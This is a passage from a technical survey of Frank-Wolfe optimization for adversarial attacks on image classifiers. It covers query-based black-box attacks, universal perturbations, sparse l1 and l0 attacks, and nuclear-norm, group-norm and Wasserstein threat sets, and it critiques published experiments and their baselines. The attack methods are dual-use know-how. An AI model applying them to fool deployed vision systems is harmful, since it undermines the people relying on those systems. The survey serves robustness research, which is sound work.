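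However, the plots for this test count iterations, and the two methods use very different numbers of queries per iteration. One coordinate-wise gradient takes 1,568 queries on MNIST, more than the average for a whole attack in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and 6,144 on CIFAR-10. With 25 random directions, the older attack could use the same number of queries to take 31 steps on MNIST or 123 on CIFAR-10. The test therefore doesn't show that the new method saves queries.

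The more natural use for variance reduction is a universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that fools the classifier on many images at once:

$$\min_\delta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_i(\delta)$ is the attack loss on image $i$ after adding $\delta$. Evaluating the objective once takes $n$ queries, so the attacker has to work with small random samples of images. That adds a second source of noise to the one from random directions.

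Huang and colleagues compared four versions of their method with the methods of Balasubramanian and Ghadimi and of Sahu and colleagues, counting both iterations and queries, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 this is almost ten times the usual radius of 8/255, and the perturbation is easy to see. Per iteration, all four new versions beat the older methods. Per query, the two versions with random directions were fastest, while the coordinate-wise versions lost their advantage. The coordinate-wise versions had a theoretical rate at least as good, so this is another case where noisy estimates that take few queries did better than the rates suggest. The version with periodic refreshes usually beat the one without, although its loss fluctuated between refreshes.

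Ye and colleagues ran a similar test with an $\ell_2$ limit. On MNIST, they looked for one perturbation that would fool a classifier on 1,131 images of the digit 1. On CIFAR-10, they used 45,628 correctly classified images from all ten classes, which must include training images because the test set has only 10,000. Estimating the full objective's gradient one coordinate at a time on this set would take 280 million queries. Their method had the highest success rate for a given number of queries on both datasets, with Huang and colleagues' method a close second on MNIST. The stochastic method of Sahu and colleagues improved quickly and then stalled, as expected if noise keeps it from converging.

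The limit in this test applies to the perturbation before it is converted into pixel changes. Ye and colleagues pass each pixel through an inverse hyperbolic tangent, add the perturbation, and transform back, which keeps every pixel in its legal range without clipping. A mid-grey pixel moves by about half the corresponding entry of the perturbation, and a nearly black or white one hardly moves, so the same perturbation changes different images by different amounts.

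These universal tests compare Frank-Wolfe methods only with each other. The results show progress among those methods, but they don't show whether an attacker should prefer a Frank-Wolfe attack to a projected attack with the same gradient estimator.

The baselines also omit attacks that don't estimate gradients. The best known is Square Attack, the black-box member of the AutoAttack ensemble. It proposes a new value for a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss improves, so each query tests a new candidate image. A Frank-Wolfe attack with 25 directions uses 50 queries before its first step. Chen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all leave Square Attack out of their baselines. Chen and colleagues therefore show better query efficiency only over two gradient-estimating attacks from 2018, and only on standard models.

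## Sparse perturbations under the ℓ1 norm

Because the LMO for the $\ell_1$ ball moves one colour value at a time, a $K$-step Frank-Wolfe attack changes at most $K$ values. It may change fewer, because the LMO can pick the same value more than once. Projecting onto an $\ell_1$ ball also sets small entries to zero, but how many depends on the gradients.

### When the budget exceeds a pixel's range

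The usual $\ell_1$ budgets are much larger than the range of a single colour value, which runs from 0 to 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), for example, uses $\varepsilon = 12$ on CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon = 60$ on ImageNet. At $\varepsilon = 12$, the LMO for the $\ell_1$ ball puts the whole 12 on one coordinate. If the first step has $\gamma_0 = 1$, clipping cuts that change to at most 1 and leaves at least eleven twelfths of the budget unused.

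Later steps recover the budget lost to clipping slowly. Each step increases the change in one coordinate, which clipping limits to 1, and shrinks the changes in all the others. After $K$ steps, the clipped perturbation therefore has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $K$, so a ten-step attack can't use all of a budget of 12. Smaller steps overshoot less but can leave more of the budget unused. With a constant $\gamma = 1/12$, twelve steps use at most 65% of it. A step can overshoot even when the budget is below 1, since a pixel with value 0.9 can only rise by 0.1.

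Earlier $\ell_1$ PGD attacks had a similar problem because they projected onto the $\ell_1$ ball and then clipped to the pixel range. Croce and Hein prove that this never gives a larger $\ell_1$ change than exact projection onto the intersection of the two sets, and often gives a smaller one, so the attack effectively cannot reach part of the threat set.

### The LMO for the ball and the pixel range together

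The Frank-Wolfe remedy is to build the pixel range into the LMO. With $g$ for the gradient, the problem is

$$\min_\delta\ \langle g, \delta\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon, \qquad x_{\text{ori}} + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

A coordinate that moves at all should move against the sign of its derivative. The room it has in that direction is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} x_{\text{ori},i} & \text{if } g_i > 0,\\ 1 - x_{\text{ori},i} & \text{if } g_i < 0.\end{cases}$$

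Writing $a_i$ for the distance moved turns the problem into

$$\max_a\ \sum_i |g_i|\,a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le a_i \le r_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i \le \varepsilon.$$

Each unit of budget used on coordinate $i$ lowers the linear function by $|g_i|$, and the coordinate can take at most $r_i$ units. So the attacker sorts the coordinates by $|g_i|$, largest first, and moves each one to the end of its range until the budget runs out. The last coordinate moved gets whatever is left. No other allocation does better, because if an allocation uses budget on one coordinate while a coordinate with larger $|g_i|$ still has room, shifting some budget to the larger one lowers the function further.

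Croce and Hein prove this formula for the steepest descent direction in projected attacks. They measure that step from the original image, so it is exactly the LMO a Frank-Wolfe attack needs. The table shows an example with four values and $\varepsilon = 1$.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Decrease in the linear function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original value | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
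| Derivative | 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Room | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Ball LMO, before clipping | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ball LMO, after clipping | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| LMO for ball and range | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 1.4 |

As on the $\ell_\infty$ ball, this makes clipping unnecessary, but it also makes the perturbation less sparse. If the original values are uniformly random, each has room to move by one half on average, so the LMO has to fill about $2\varepsilon$ coordinates. Croce and Hein compute an expected 24.7 for $\varepsilon = 12$. Ten steps can then change around 250 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, while ten steps with the LMO for the ball alone would change at most ten.

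Frank-Wolfe also has little speed advantage over exact projection here. Its sorting step takes on the order of $d \log d$ operations, and Croce and Hein show that projecting onto the same set takes no more than that.

### The December 2025 comparison

Korotkova and Katrutsa tested $\ell_1$ attacks on three standard models: logistic regression on MNIST, and a ResNet-56 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images of each dataset. Their stated problem has no pixel-range constraint, and their LMO is for the $\ell_1$ ball alone. The table gives results at their largest budgets, 0.5 on MNIST and 64/255 on CIFAR-10. It leaves out the transformer's ten-step results, which have a separate problem.

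| Model and clean accuracy | Attack | Steps | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average values changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, 92.68% | PGD | 3 | 92.63 | 569 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 3 | 87.21 | 1.01 |
| ResNet-56, 94.37% | PGD | 10 | 94.19 | 2,957 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 10 | 92.08 | 2.78 |
| | Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 10 | 92.13 | 2.01 |
| | Away-step Frank-Wolfe | 10 | 92.10 | 2.79 |
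| Vision transformer, 97.28% | PGD | 5 | 97.28 | 36,217 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 5 | 97.21 | 1.91 |

Frank-Wolfe is the stronger attack on every model. It caused ResNet-56 to misclassify 229 of 10,000 images, compared with 18 for PGD. The first step, which changes one colour value, was enough for 149 of the 229.

The total change allowed, however, is only 64/255, which is a quarter of one colour value's range and about 1/48 of the $\varepsilon = 12$ that Croce and Hein use on the same dataset. With such a small budget, the LMO for the $\ell_1$ ball is nearly the right one, since many colour values can change by the full amount and stay within their valid range. It would be badly wrong at $\varepsilon = 12$, so these results are little guide to how the attack would perform there.

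The ℓ1 budget is effectively even smaller for the transformer. FGSM changed 150,528 values per image, so the model must take images enlarged to 224 × 224. The enlargement turns each original value into about 49 values, and the attack can concentrate on only a few of them. Five Frank-Wolfe steps made the transformer misclassify seven more images.

#### Was PGD taking sensible steps?

PGD's perturbations on ResNet-56 changed 96% of the values. Exact projection onto an $\ell_1$ ball reduces the size of every entry by the same amount and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero, so the result is usually sparse. But if each step uses only the signs of the gradient, all entries start at the same size, and the projection shrinks them equally without setting any to zero. A budget of 64/255 spread over 3,072 values changes each by about 1/48 of a brightness level, so rounding the image to 8 bits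 would erase the perturbation.

Korotkova and Katrutsa don't state PGD's step rule, so signed steps are only the most likely explanation for its dense perturbations. Gradient steps too short to reach the boundary, or rescaling in place of projection, would also produce them. PGD's perturbations were less dense on the other models, changing about 70% of the values on MNIST and 24% on the transformer. Whatever the rule, PGD spread a very small budget over hundreds or thousands of values.

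A PGD attack designed for the $\ell_1$ norm would have tied with Frank-Wolfe after one step. A steepest descent step of length $\varepsilon$ for this norm ends at a corner of the ball, which projection leaves unchanged, and a Frank-Wolfe step with $\gamma_0 = 1$ ends at the same corner. In the experiment, ResNet-56's accuracy after one step was 94.26% with PGD and 92.88% with Frank-Wolfe. This difference must come from the step direction, the step length or the implementation, not from projection-free optimization.

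#### The timings

One PGD step on ResNet-56 took 162 milliseconds per image and one Frank-Wolfe step took 1.27 milliseconds, a ratio of 128. The $\ell_1$ projection can account for about 8 milliseconds of the 161-millisecond difference, because FGSM has no projection and still took 154 milliseconds. FGSM requires the same network computation as a single Frank-Wolfe step.

Batching may explain the rest. Korotkova and Katrutsa timed the away-step attack one image at a time, and a step took 251 milliseconds, the same order of magnitude as FGSM. On the transformer, which itself takes much longer to run, five steps took 1.94 seconds with Frank-Wolfe and 2.09 seconds with PGD.

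#### A repeated row

The published ten-step result for Frank-Wolfe on the transformer is almost certainly a copying error. It lists accuracies of 94.00%, 93.62%, 93.09% and 92.08% at the four budgets, with 2.78 values changed on average, and all five numbers are identical to those for ten steps on ResNet-56. They also show a much stronger attack than the five-step result does. The momentum version, with the same number of steps on the transformer, leaves accuracy at 97.22% at the largest budget. The claim that plain Frank-Wolfe clearly beats the other methods on the transformer depends on this ten-step result.

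#### Momentum and away steps

The results of the three Frank-Wolfe variants on ResNet-56 differ by at most five images. Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that the modified versions do slightly worse because their perturbations are too sparse. That could explain the momentum variant's result, but the away-step attack changed as many values as the plain one, so its perturbations were no sparser.

After one step, the away-step attack is weaker, leaving 93.23% accuracy compared with 92.88% for the others. Its first step was probably half as long. At every budget where the comparison is possible, its one-step accuracy is within 0.01 points of plain Frank-Wolfe's at half that budget. The paper also shows a pairwise attack changing an image's classification from "dog" to "cat" with a budget of only 1/255, but this is a single image, and the tables have no pairwise results.

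### Projected attacks with sparse steps

Croce and Hein showed how much the density of a step matters by testing SLIDE, a 2019 PGD attack for the $\ell_1$ norm that changes only the coordinates with the largest derivatives, all by the same amount. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model, trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, after 100 attack steps at $\varepsilon = 12$.

| Share of values in each step | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
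| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values in each step, about | 3 | 9 | 31 | 92 | 307 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 34.0 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

Steps that move a tenth of the values make the attack very weak, so signed steps on all of them would probably do even worse. That fits PGD's failure in the December 2025 comparison. At the left end of the table, steps on three values were also much worse than steps on 31, which suggests Frank-Wolfe would also do badly, since the LMO for the ℓ1 ball moves only one value. Croce and Hein say that one-coordinate steps don't work well when the attack has few iterations.

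$\ell_1$-APGD adapts both its step size and the number of values it changes per step. It starts by moving a fifth of the values and later bases the number on how many values differ from the original in the best attacked image so far. The stronger version runs 30% of its steps in a ball of radius $3\varepsilon$ and 30% in one of radius $2\varepsilon$, then projects the result onto the real threat set and continues from there. It uses larger balls because high-loss images tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the $\ell_1$ ball, which are hard to find from inside that ball but lie in the interior of a larger one.

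The next table compares it with other attacks on four robust CIFAR-10 models at $\varepsilon = 12$. Each attack had 100 steps, except the elastic-net attack, which had 900. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary.

| Model trained against | Elastic-net | SLIDE | Brendel-Bethge | $\ell_1$-APGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_1$ | 64.6 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 |
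| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 55.3 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | 40.3 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 14.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 |

$\ell_1$-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on eleven of twelve models. The exception was a defence known for masking gradients. Exact projection added little time: $\ell_1$-APGD took 27 seconds to run 100 steps on 1,000 images, while SLIDE, which uses an approximate projection, took 25 seconds.

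Korotkova and Katrutsa do not include $\ell_1$-APGD, the baseline a Frank-Wolfe attack has to beat. A fair test would run both attacks at $\varepsilon = 12$ and give Frank-Wolfe the LMO for the intersection of the $\ell_1$ ball and the pixel range. Frank-Wolfe might do reasonably well there, because Croce and Hein observe that the later steps of $\ell_1$-APGD change around $2\varepsilon$ values, about as many as steps from this LMO change from the start. They also warn that such sparse steps make slow progress early on.

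Sparsity also matters in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE attacks, it stayed resistant to SLIDE but lost nearly all resistance to $\ell_1$-APGD. This is the catastrophic overfitting familiar from one-step $\ell_\infty$ training, but it occurred with a ten-step attack. Training on ten-step $\ell_1$-APGD avoided it. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations are all about equally sparse, so training on them leaves out the rest of the threat set. A short Frank-Wolfe attack that uses the LMO for the $\ell_1$ ball might have the same weakness, since it never changes more values than it takes steps.

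### Counting the changed values directly

An attacker who wants few changes can also minimize their number, the $\ell_0$ "norm", and let each value move as far as its range allows. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function,

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

in which each term is near 0 for an unchanged value and near 1 for a clearly changed one. The attack takes gradient steps on the sum of this function, divided by $d$, and a classification loss. After each step it sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified and falls while it is not.

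With 1,000 iterations, σ-zero had to change a median of 5 values on both a standard ImageNet ResNet-18 and a standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet. On the WideResNet, 24 changes were enough for 99.2% of images. Robust models required more changes, with medians of 11 for a CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 32 for one trained with $\ell_1$-APGD.

The average of 2.78 changed values in the Frank-Wolfe experiment covers attacks that mostly failed, and each attack's total change was limited to a quarter of one value's range. By contrast, an attacker who can push a handful of values to their limits can fool the classifier on nearly every image.

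### Frank-Wolfe with a sparse mask

The set of perturbations with at most $k$ changed values is not convex, so Frank-Wolfe cannot use it as it stands. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, get around this by splitting the perturbation into two parts, $\delta = s \odot p$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $s$ says which values change, and $p$ says by how much:

$$\min_{s,\,p}\ f(x_{\text{ori}} + s\odot p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s \in [0,1]^d,\quad \|s\|_1 \le k,\quad \|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

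Both constraint sets are convex, and each has a simple LMO. The LMO for $p$ returns the usual signed vector. The LMO for $s$ puts a 1 at the $k$ coordinates where the gradient with respect to $s$ is most negative, or at every coordinate with a negative gradient if there are fewer than $k$. This is the same filling rule as for the ball and pixel range, with a room of 1 for every coordinate.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $p$ is $s \odot \nabla f$ and the gradient with respect to $s$ is $p \odot \nabla f$. If both parts start at zero, both gradients are zero and the attack makes no progress, so at least one part must start at a nonzero value. The step size is $1/(2^{r}\sqrt{t+1})$, where the attacker increases the whole number $r$ until the loss improves.

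The table gives untargeted success rates on Inception V3 for 5,000 ImageNet images. $\varepsilon$ is in brightness levels, so 255 means no limit on the size of a change. SparseFool and GreedyFool are earlier sparse attacks, and GreedyFool uses a generator network trained beforehand.

| $\varepsilon$ | Values allowed, $k$ | SparseFool | GreedyFool | SAIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 255 | 20 | 4.39% | 7.58% | 60.16% |
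| 255 | 100 | 32.14% | 35.33% | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79% | 2.39% | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 27.54% | 23.15% | 90.03% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 38.92% | 40.52% | 89.02% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 82.24% | 77.25% | 100% |

SAIF leads by a wide margin in almost every comparison, and it also leads in targeted attacks. When the attacks could change 100 values by any amount, SAIF reached the chosen label on 56% of images and GreedyFool on 0.4%.

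Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for at most $k$ changed values, but the algorithm as printed does not guarantee that maximum. It constrains $\|s\|_1$ for the mask $s$, which also allows averages of $k$-sparse masks that are not $k$-sparse themselves, and it has no step that trims the mask.

With $k = 1$, SAIF reportedly fools a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 network on 91.2% of images, compared with 10.8% for SparseFool. On the standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet, σ-zero needed at least five changes for half of the images. The difference between the networks seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 91.2% figure would be easy to check by setting each of an image's 3,072 values in turn to both ends of its range, which takes 6,144 forward passes per image.

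The ImageNet results are more plausible. With 100 values to change and no limit on the size of each change, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images on a standard ResNet-18, close to SAIF's 100% on Inception V3 and ResNet-50. σ-zero took 0.06 seconds per image, compared with an average of 15 seconds for SAIF, though it ran on a newer graphics card and a smaller network. Unlike σ-zero, SAIF also limits how far each value may move.

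It is unclear whether Frank-Wolfe is responsible for SAIF's results. Imtiaz and colleagues argue that Frank-Wolfe avoids the poor solutions that projection can produce, but their ablations only remove the sparsity constraint or change the loss. They don't run PGD on the same mask and perturbation, which would be a simple test because projection onto the mask's constraint set also reduces to a sort.

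### Sparse perturbations as explanations

A sparse attack also points to the parts of an image that a prediction depends on. Imtiaz and colleagues measure how well the changed pixels $A$ match the box $S$ that human annotators drew around the main object, using the score

$$\frac{|A \cap S|}{|S| + |A \setminus S|}.$$

On ResNet-50, SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones, while the three baselines scored at most 0.006. But the score rewards the number of changed pixels as well as their position. If the box covers a quarter of a 299 × 299 image, 200 changed pixels score at most 0.009 even if all of them are inside it, and 2,000 score at most 0.09. An attack that changes fewer pixels gets a lower score however well it aims. (The paper gives $k$ as 2,000 in the text and 200 in the table's caption, which makes the scores harder to interpret.)

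In *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021) wanted perturbations that people could interpret visually. They found the ordinary $\ell_1$ attack too slow on high-resolution images because it changes only one value per step. Their version changes the fraction $q$ of values with the largest derivatives by equal amounts, as SLIDE does.

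Changing $m = qd$ values in each step is compatible with Frank-Wolfe if the values share the budget equally, so that each moves by $\varepsilon/m$. This is exactly the solution the linear minimization oracle (LMO) returns for an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ with the added constraint that no value may change by more than $\varepsilon/m$. Averaging these solutions gives an ordinary Frank-Wolfe attack on a smaller convex set, and $K$ steps change at most $mK$ values. The published pseudocode needs correcting to implement this attack, because it never uses $\varepsilon$ and adds each new solution without shrinking the old perturbation.

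Roberts and Tsiligkaridis ran 30-step Frank-Wolfe attacks, each taking less than a second per image, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained to resist $\ell_2$ attacks. They used a robust model because its perturbations tend to contain features that people recognize. To explain a mistake, they increased the model's confidence in either its wrong answer or the right one. When the model mistook a sidewinder for a horned viper, strengthening the wrong answer made the spikes above the snake's eyes more pronounced. For a misclassified mosque, strengthening the right answer added something like a minaret, which suggests that most mosques in the training data have one. The figure caption describes these perturbations as $\ell_2$ attacks, although the text presents the sparse version as the method for explaining mistakes.

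Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used the sparse attack to generate images of a class from random noise. For "white shark" it produced a fin and a black-and-white body, while the $\ell_2$ attack seemed to add a diving cage. The $\ell_1$ budget was about 13,600, more than 200 times Croce and Hein's ImageNet budget, so these images show what the model has learned and are not small perturbations. They did little selection of the examples, but report no success rates or test of whether the images help people predict the model's errors.

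## Threat sets where projection is expensive

Exact projection took little time even on the $\ell_1$ ball, so Frank-Wolfe can save much time per step only on threat sets with slower projections. Researchers have tried it on two such sets: nuclear-norm balls, which favour perturbations built from a few simple patterns, and Wasserstein balls, which let the attacker move brightness between pixels.

### What each operation takes

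Combettes and Pokutta reviewed how many arithmetic operations linear minimization and projection need on sets common in optimization. The table lists the sets that matter for attacks and adds the Wasserstein ball from *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020). The last column shows how the number of operations grows, first for linear minimization and then for projection.

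| Threat set | LMO | Projection | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | take the gradient's signs | clip each value | $d$; $d$ |
| $\ell_2$ ball | rescale the gradient | shorten the perturbation if it is too long | $d$; $d$ |
| $\ell_1$ ball | find the largest entry | find a threshold by sorting or selection, then shrink all entries by it | $d$; $d$ or $d\log d$ |
| Other $\ell_p$ balls | closed form | iterative method | $d$; $d$ per iteration |
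| Nuclear-norm ball, $h \times w$ matrix | leading pair of singular vectors | full singular value decomposition | $hw$ per matrix-vector product; $hw\min(h,w)$ |
| Wasserstein ball | weigh up destinations for each pixel's brightness | the same, plus a sort for each pixel | $d^2$; $d^2\log d$ (per trial value of one multiplier) |

In the first two rows, both operations pass over the image only once or twice, which takes negligible time compared with the billions of multiplications in one forward pass of a network such as Inception V3. On these balls, one attack can therefore be faster than another only if it needs fewer gradients. For the $\ell_1$ ball, Combettes and Pokutta found the LMO about 100 times faster than projection on large random vectors, but both take little time compared with running a large network.

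Linear minimization can't be much harder than projection on any bounded convex set, as *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) announces in its title. To see why, take the gradient $g$ and a large number $\lambda$, and project the point $-\lambda g$ onto the set of allowed perturbations. The projection minimizes $\|\delta + \lambda g\|_2^2$, which is the same as minimizing

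$$\langle g, \delta\rangle + \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\lambda}.$$

If no allowed perturbation is longer than $R$, the second term is at most $R^2/(2\lambda)$. One projection can therefore approximate the LMO to any desired accuracy if $\lambda$ is large enough. How much time the LMO saves over projection depends on the set.

### The nuclear norm and its oracle

One colour channel of an image is a matrix with $h$ rows and $w$ columns. Its singular value decomposition writes it as a weighted sum of simple patterns,

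$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0,$$

where the $u_k$ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the $v_k$. Each pattern $u_k v_k^\top$ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values $\sigma_k$. It plays the part for patterns that the $\ell_1$ norm plays for pixels.

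To derive the LMO for a ball of radius $\rho$, let $G$ be the gradient for the channel and $\Delta = \sum_k s_k a_k b_k^\top$ the decomposition of an allowed perturbation. Then

$$\langle G, \Delta\rangle = \sum_k s_k\, a_k^\top G\, b_k \ \ge\ -\sigma_1(G)\sum_k s_k \ \ge\ -\rho\,\sigma_1(G),$$

because $a^\top G b$ is never below $-\sigma_1(G)$ for unit vectors $a$ and $b$. The perturbation $-\rho\, u_1 v_1^\top$, made from the gradient's leading pair, attains the bound. The attacker thus puts the whole budget on one pattern, and $K$ steps from the original image give a perturbation of rank at most $K$.

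The Lanczos algorithm finds the leading pair of singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix. Projection requires all the singular values, since it shrinks them by a common threshold before reassembling the matrix.

The nuclear-norm ball is the textbook example of a set that favours Frank-Wolfe, but images are small enough matrices that projecting onto it adds little arithmetic to an attack. Projection requires a full singular value decomposition, which takes very roughly $20n^3$ operations for an $n \times n$ matrix, or about 700 million for the three channels of a 224 × 224 image. A forward and backward pass through ResNet-50 takes around 16 billion, so projection would add about 4%. Its share of the running time could be larger, because graphics processors handle decompositions less efficiently than convolutions.

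### Frank-Wolfe and PGD on the same nuclear ball

Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) introduced the nuclear-norm attack FWnucl in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*. It uses the plain Frank-Wolfe iteration with line search or the short-step rule, and clips only the final image to the valid pixel range. They say computational efficiency was not their focus, so their experiments mainly measure attack strength.

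The preprint also reports PGD results on the nuclear ball, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent after 20 attack steps on models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ PGD. Without an attack, the three models score 81.25%, 98.38% and 99.12%.

| Robust model | Radius | Frank-Wolfe | Frank-Wolfe, random start | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 44.28 | 34.64 | 78.38 |
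| | 3 | 3.06 | 0.45 | 74.46 |
| | 5 | 0.19 | – | 58.57 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 1 | 95.26 | 95.00 | 95.36 |
| | 3 | 92.76 | 85.37 | 87.48 |
| | 5 | 90.39 | – | 69.50 |
| MNIST, SmallCNN | 1 | 98.19 | 98.03 | 98.15 |
| | 3 | 96.66 | 92.35 | 93.20 |
| | 5 | 94.50 | – | 80.51 |

Frank-Wolfe is far stronger than PGD on CIFAR-10, but this is better evidence of a poor PGD run than of a problem with projection. The ball of radius 5 contains the ball of radius 1, so PGD at radius 5 could have used any perturbation that Frank-Wolfe found at radius 1. Yet accuracy was 14 points higher under PGD. A badly chosen step size seems the most likely cause.

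On MNIST, Frank-Wolfe was less effective than PGD. At radius 5, LeNet's accuracy was still 86.61% after 100 Frank-Wolfe steps, compared with 69.50% after 20 PGD steps. A random start put Frank-Wolfe slightly ahead of PGD at radius 3, so part of PGD's lead at that radius may come from where the attack starts.

### What low-rank perturbations look like

Kazemi and colleagues describe the effect as blurring. On MNIST the attack changed nearly every pixel, by 1 to 5 brightness levels out of 255, because a rank-one pattern is usually nonzero across the whole matrix. On photographs the changes were smoother than PGD's and concentrated around the main object, such as an animal's head or body.

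They also report that, at radius 1, PGD changed about 11 times as many ImageNet pixel values as their attack. Rounding probably explains much of this. A rank-one perturbation with nuclear norm 1 changes a 224 × 224 channel by a root-mean-square of only 1.1 brightness levels, so the change rounds to zero wherever the pattern is faint.

### Tests against other norms

*Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022), the journal version, compares the attack with AutoAttack on stronger robust models. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with a clean accuracy of 85.6%, accuracy fell to 36.5% under the nuclear-norm attack at radius 1 and to 53.9% under AutoAttack at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The two attacks search different sets, however, so the result does not show that Frank-Wolfe is the better optimizer.

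The radii are hard to compare too. A matrix's $\ell_2$ length can't exceed its nuclear norm, since the square root of the sum of its squared singular values is at most their sum. Yet the perturbations on this model had an average nuclear norm of 1.00 and an average $\ell_2$ length of 1.49. These numbers would fit if each of the three colour channels had its own nuclear-norm limit of 1 and the reported nuclear norm were an average over channels, since the $\ell_2$ length could then reach $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$.

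AutoAttack's reported average perturbation length on the same model, 0.54, may include failed attacks counted as unchanged images. AutoAttack fooled the model on about 32% of the images, so the successful perturbations would then average about 1.7. That is close to the maximum of 1.74 at 8/255 and slightly longer than the nuclear attack's perturbations.

An $\ell_2$ attack is a fairer opponent than an $\ell_\infty$ attack, since neither the $\ell_2$ norm nor the nuclear norm caps each pixel separately. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the results were as follows, in percent:

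| Radius, in each attack's own norm | Nuclear Frank-Wolfe | $\ell_2$ PGD | $\ell_2$ AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67.22 | 69.38 | 66.63 |
| 1.0 | 33.31 | 41.01 | 33.37 |
| 1.5 | 11.54 | 18.86 | 9.57 |

The nuclear-norm attack beats plain PGD and performs about as well as AutoAttack. If its perturbations were again about 1.5 times the radius in length, AutoAttack achieved a similar effect with shorter ones.

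The nuclear attack's most favourable result is on ImageNet, against a ResNet-50 trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At radius 3 it reduced accuracy to 24.9%, close to the 25.2% that AutoAttack reached at 8/255, but its successful perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 3.6, compared with 11.8 for AutoAttack's. The difference may be due to the model's training as much as to the low-rank structure, because a model trained on small changes to every pixel may be weak against larger changes to some of them. An $\ell_2$ attack of length 3.6 on the same model would help to separate the two explanations.

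A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some $\ell_p$ radius changes the prediction. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that structured perturbations may get past such defences. For a single channel, this can't work against an $\ell_2$ certificate at the same radius, because the nuclear ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball. If three channels have separate budgets, the certified radius must be $\sqrt3$ times larger to cover all the allowed perturbations.

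### Patches from the group norm

To confine the changes to patches, the attacker divides the image into groups of pixels, such as rectangles, and adds up the nuclear norms of the groups:

$$\|\delta\|_{\mathcal G} = \sum_{g \in \mathcal G} \|\delta[g]\|_{\text{nuc}}.$$

One unit of budget used in group $g$ lowers the linear approximation by at most the largest singular value of that group's gradient block. The LMO therefore puts the whole budget into the group where this value is largest, as a single rank-one pattern. Each step changes one patch, just as each step on the $\ell_1$ ball changes one value. Weights on the groups can allow larger changes in busy regions, where people notice them less.

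The formula in both papers chooses the group by the nuclear norm of its gradient block, which is the wrong criterion. If one block has singular values 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the formula selects the second, even though the gain per unit of budget is 3 in the first block and only 2 in the second. The resulting step still satisfies the constraint but is weaker. The preprint's appendix gives the dual norm correctly.

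In the journal version, the group attack at radius 5 reduced the accuracy of a robust MNIST LeNet from 99.5% to 44% on 1,000 images. AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2 reduced it to 43.7%. The successful group perturbations changed 90 pixels on average, while AutoAttack's changed 556. However, some of the group attack's changes spanned nearly the full range from black to white.

### Moving brightness at a price

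The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats an image as piles of brightness and measures how much work it takes to rearrange them into another image. A transport plan $\Pi$ lists the amount $\Pi_{ij}$ that moves from position $i$ to position $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. Wu and colleagues write the attack as an optimization over plans:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0}\ f(\Pi^\top \mathbf 1) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1 = x_{\text{ori}}, \quad \langle \Pi, C\rangle \le \varepsilon B.$$

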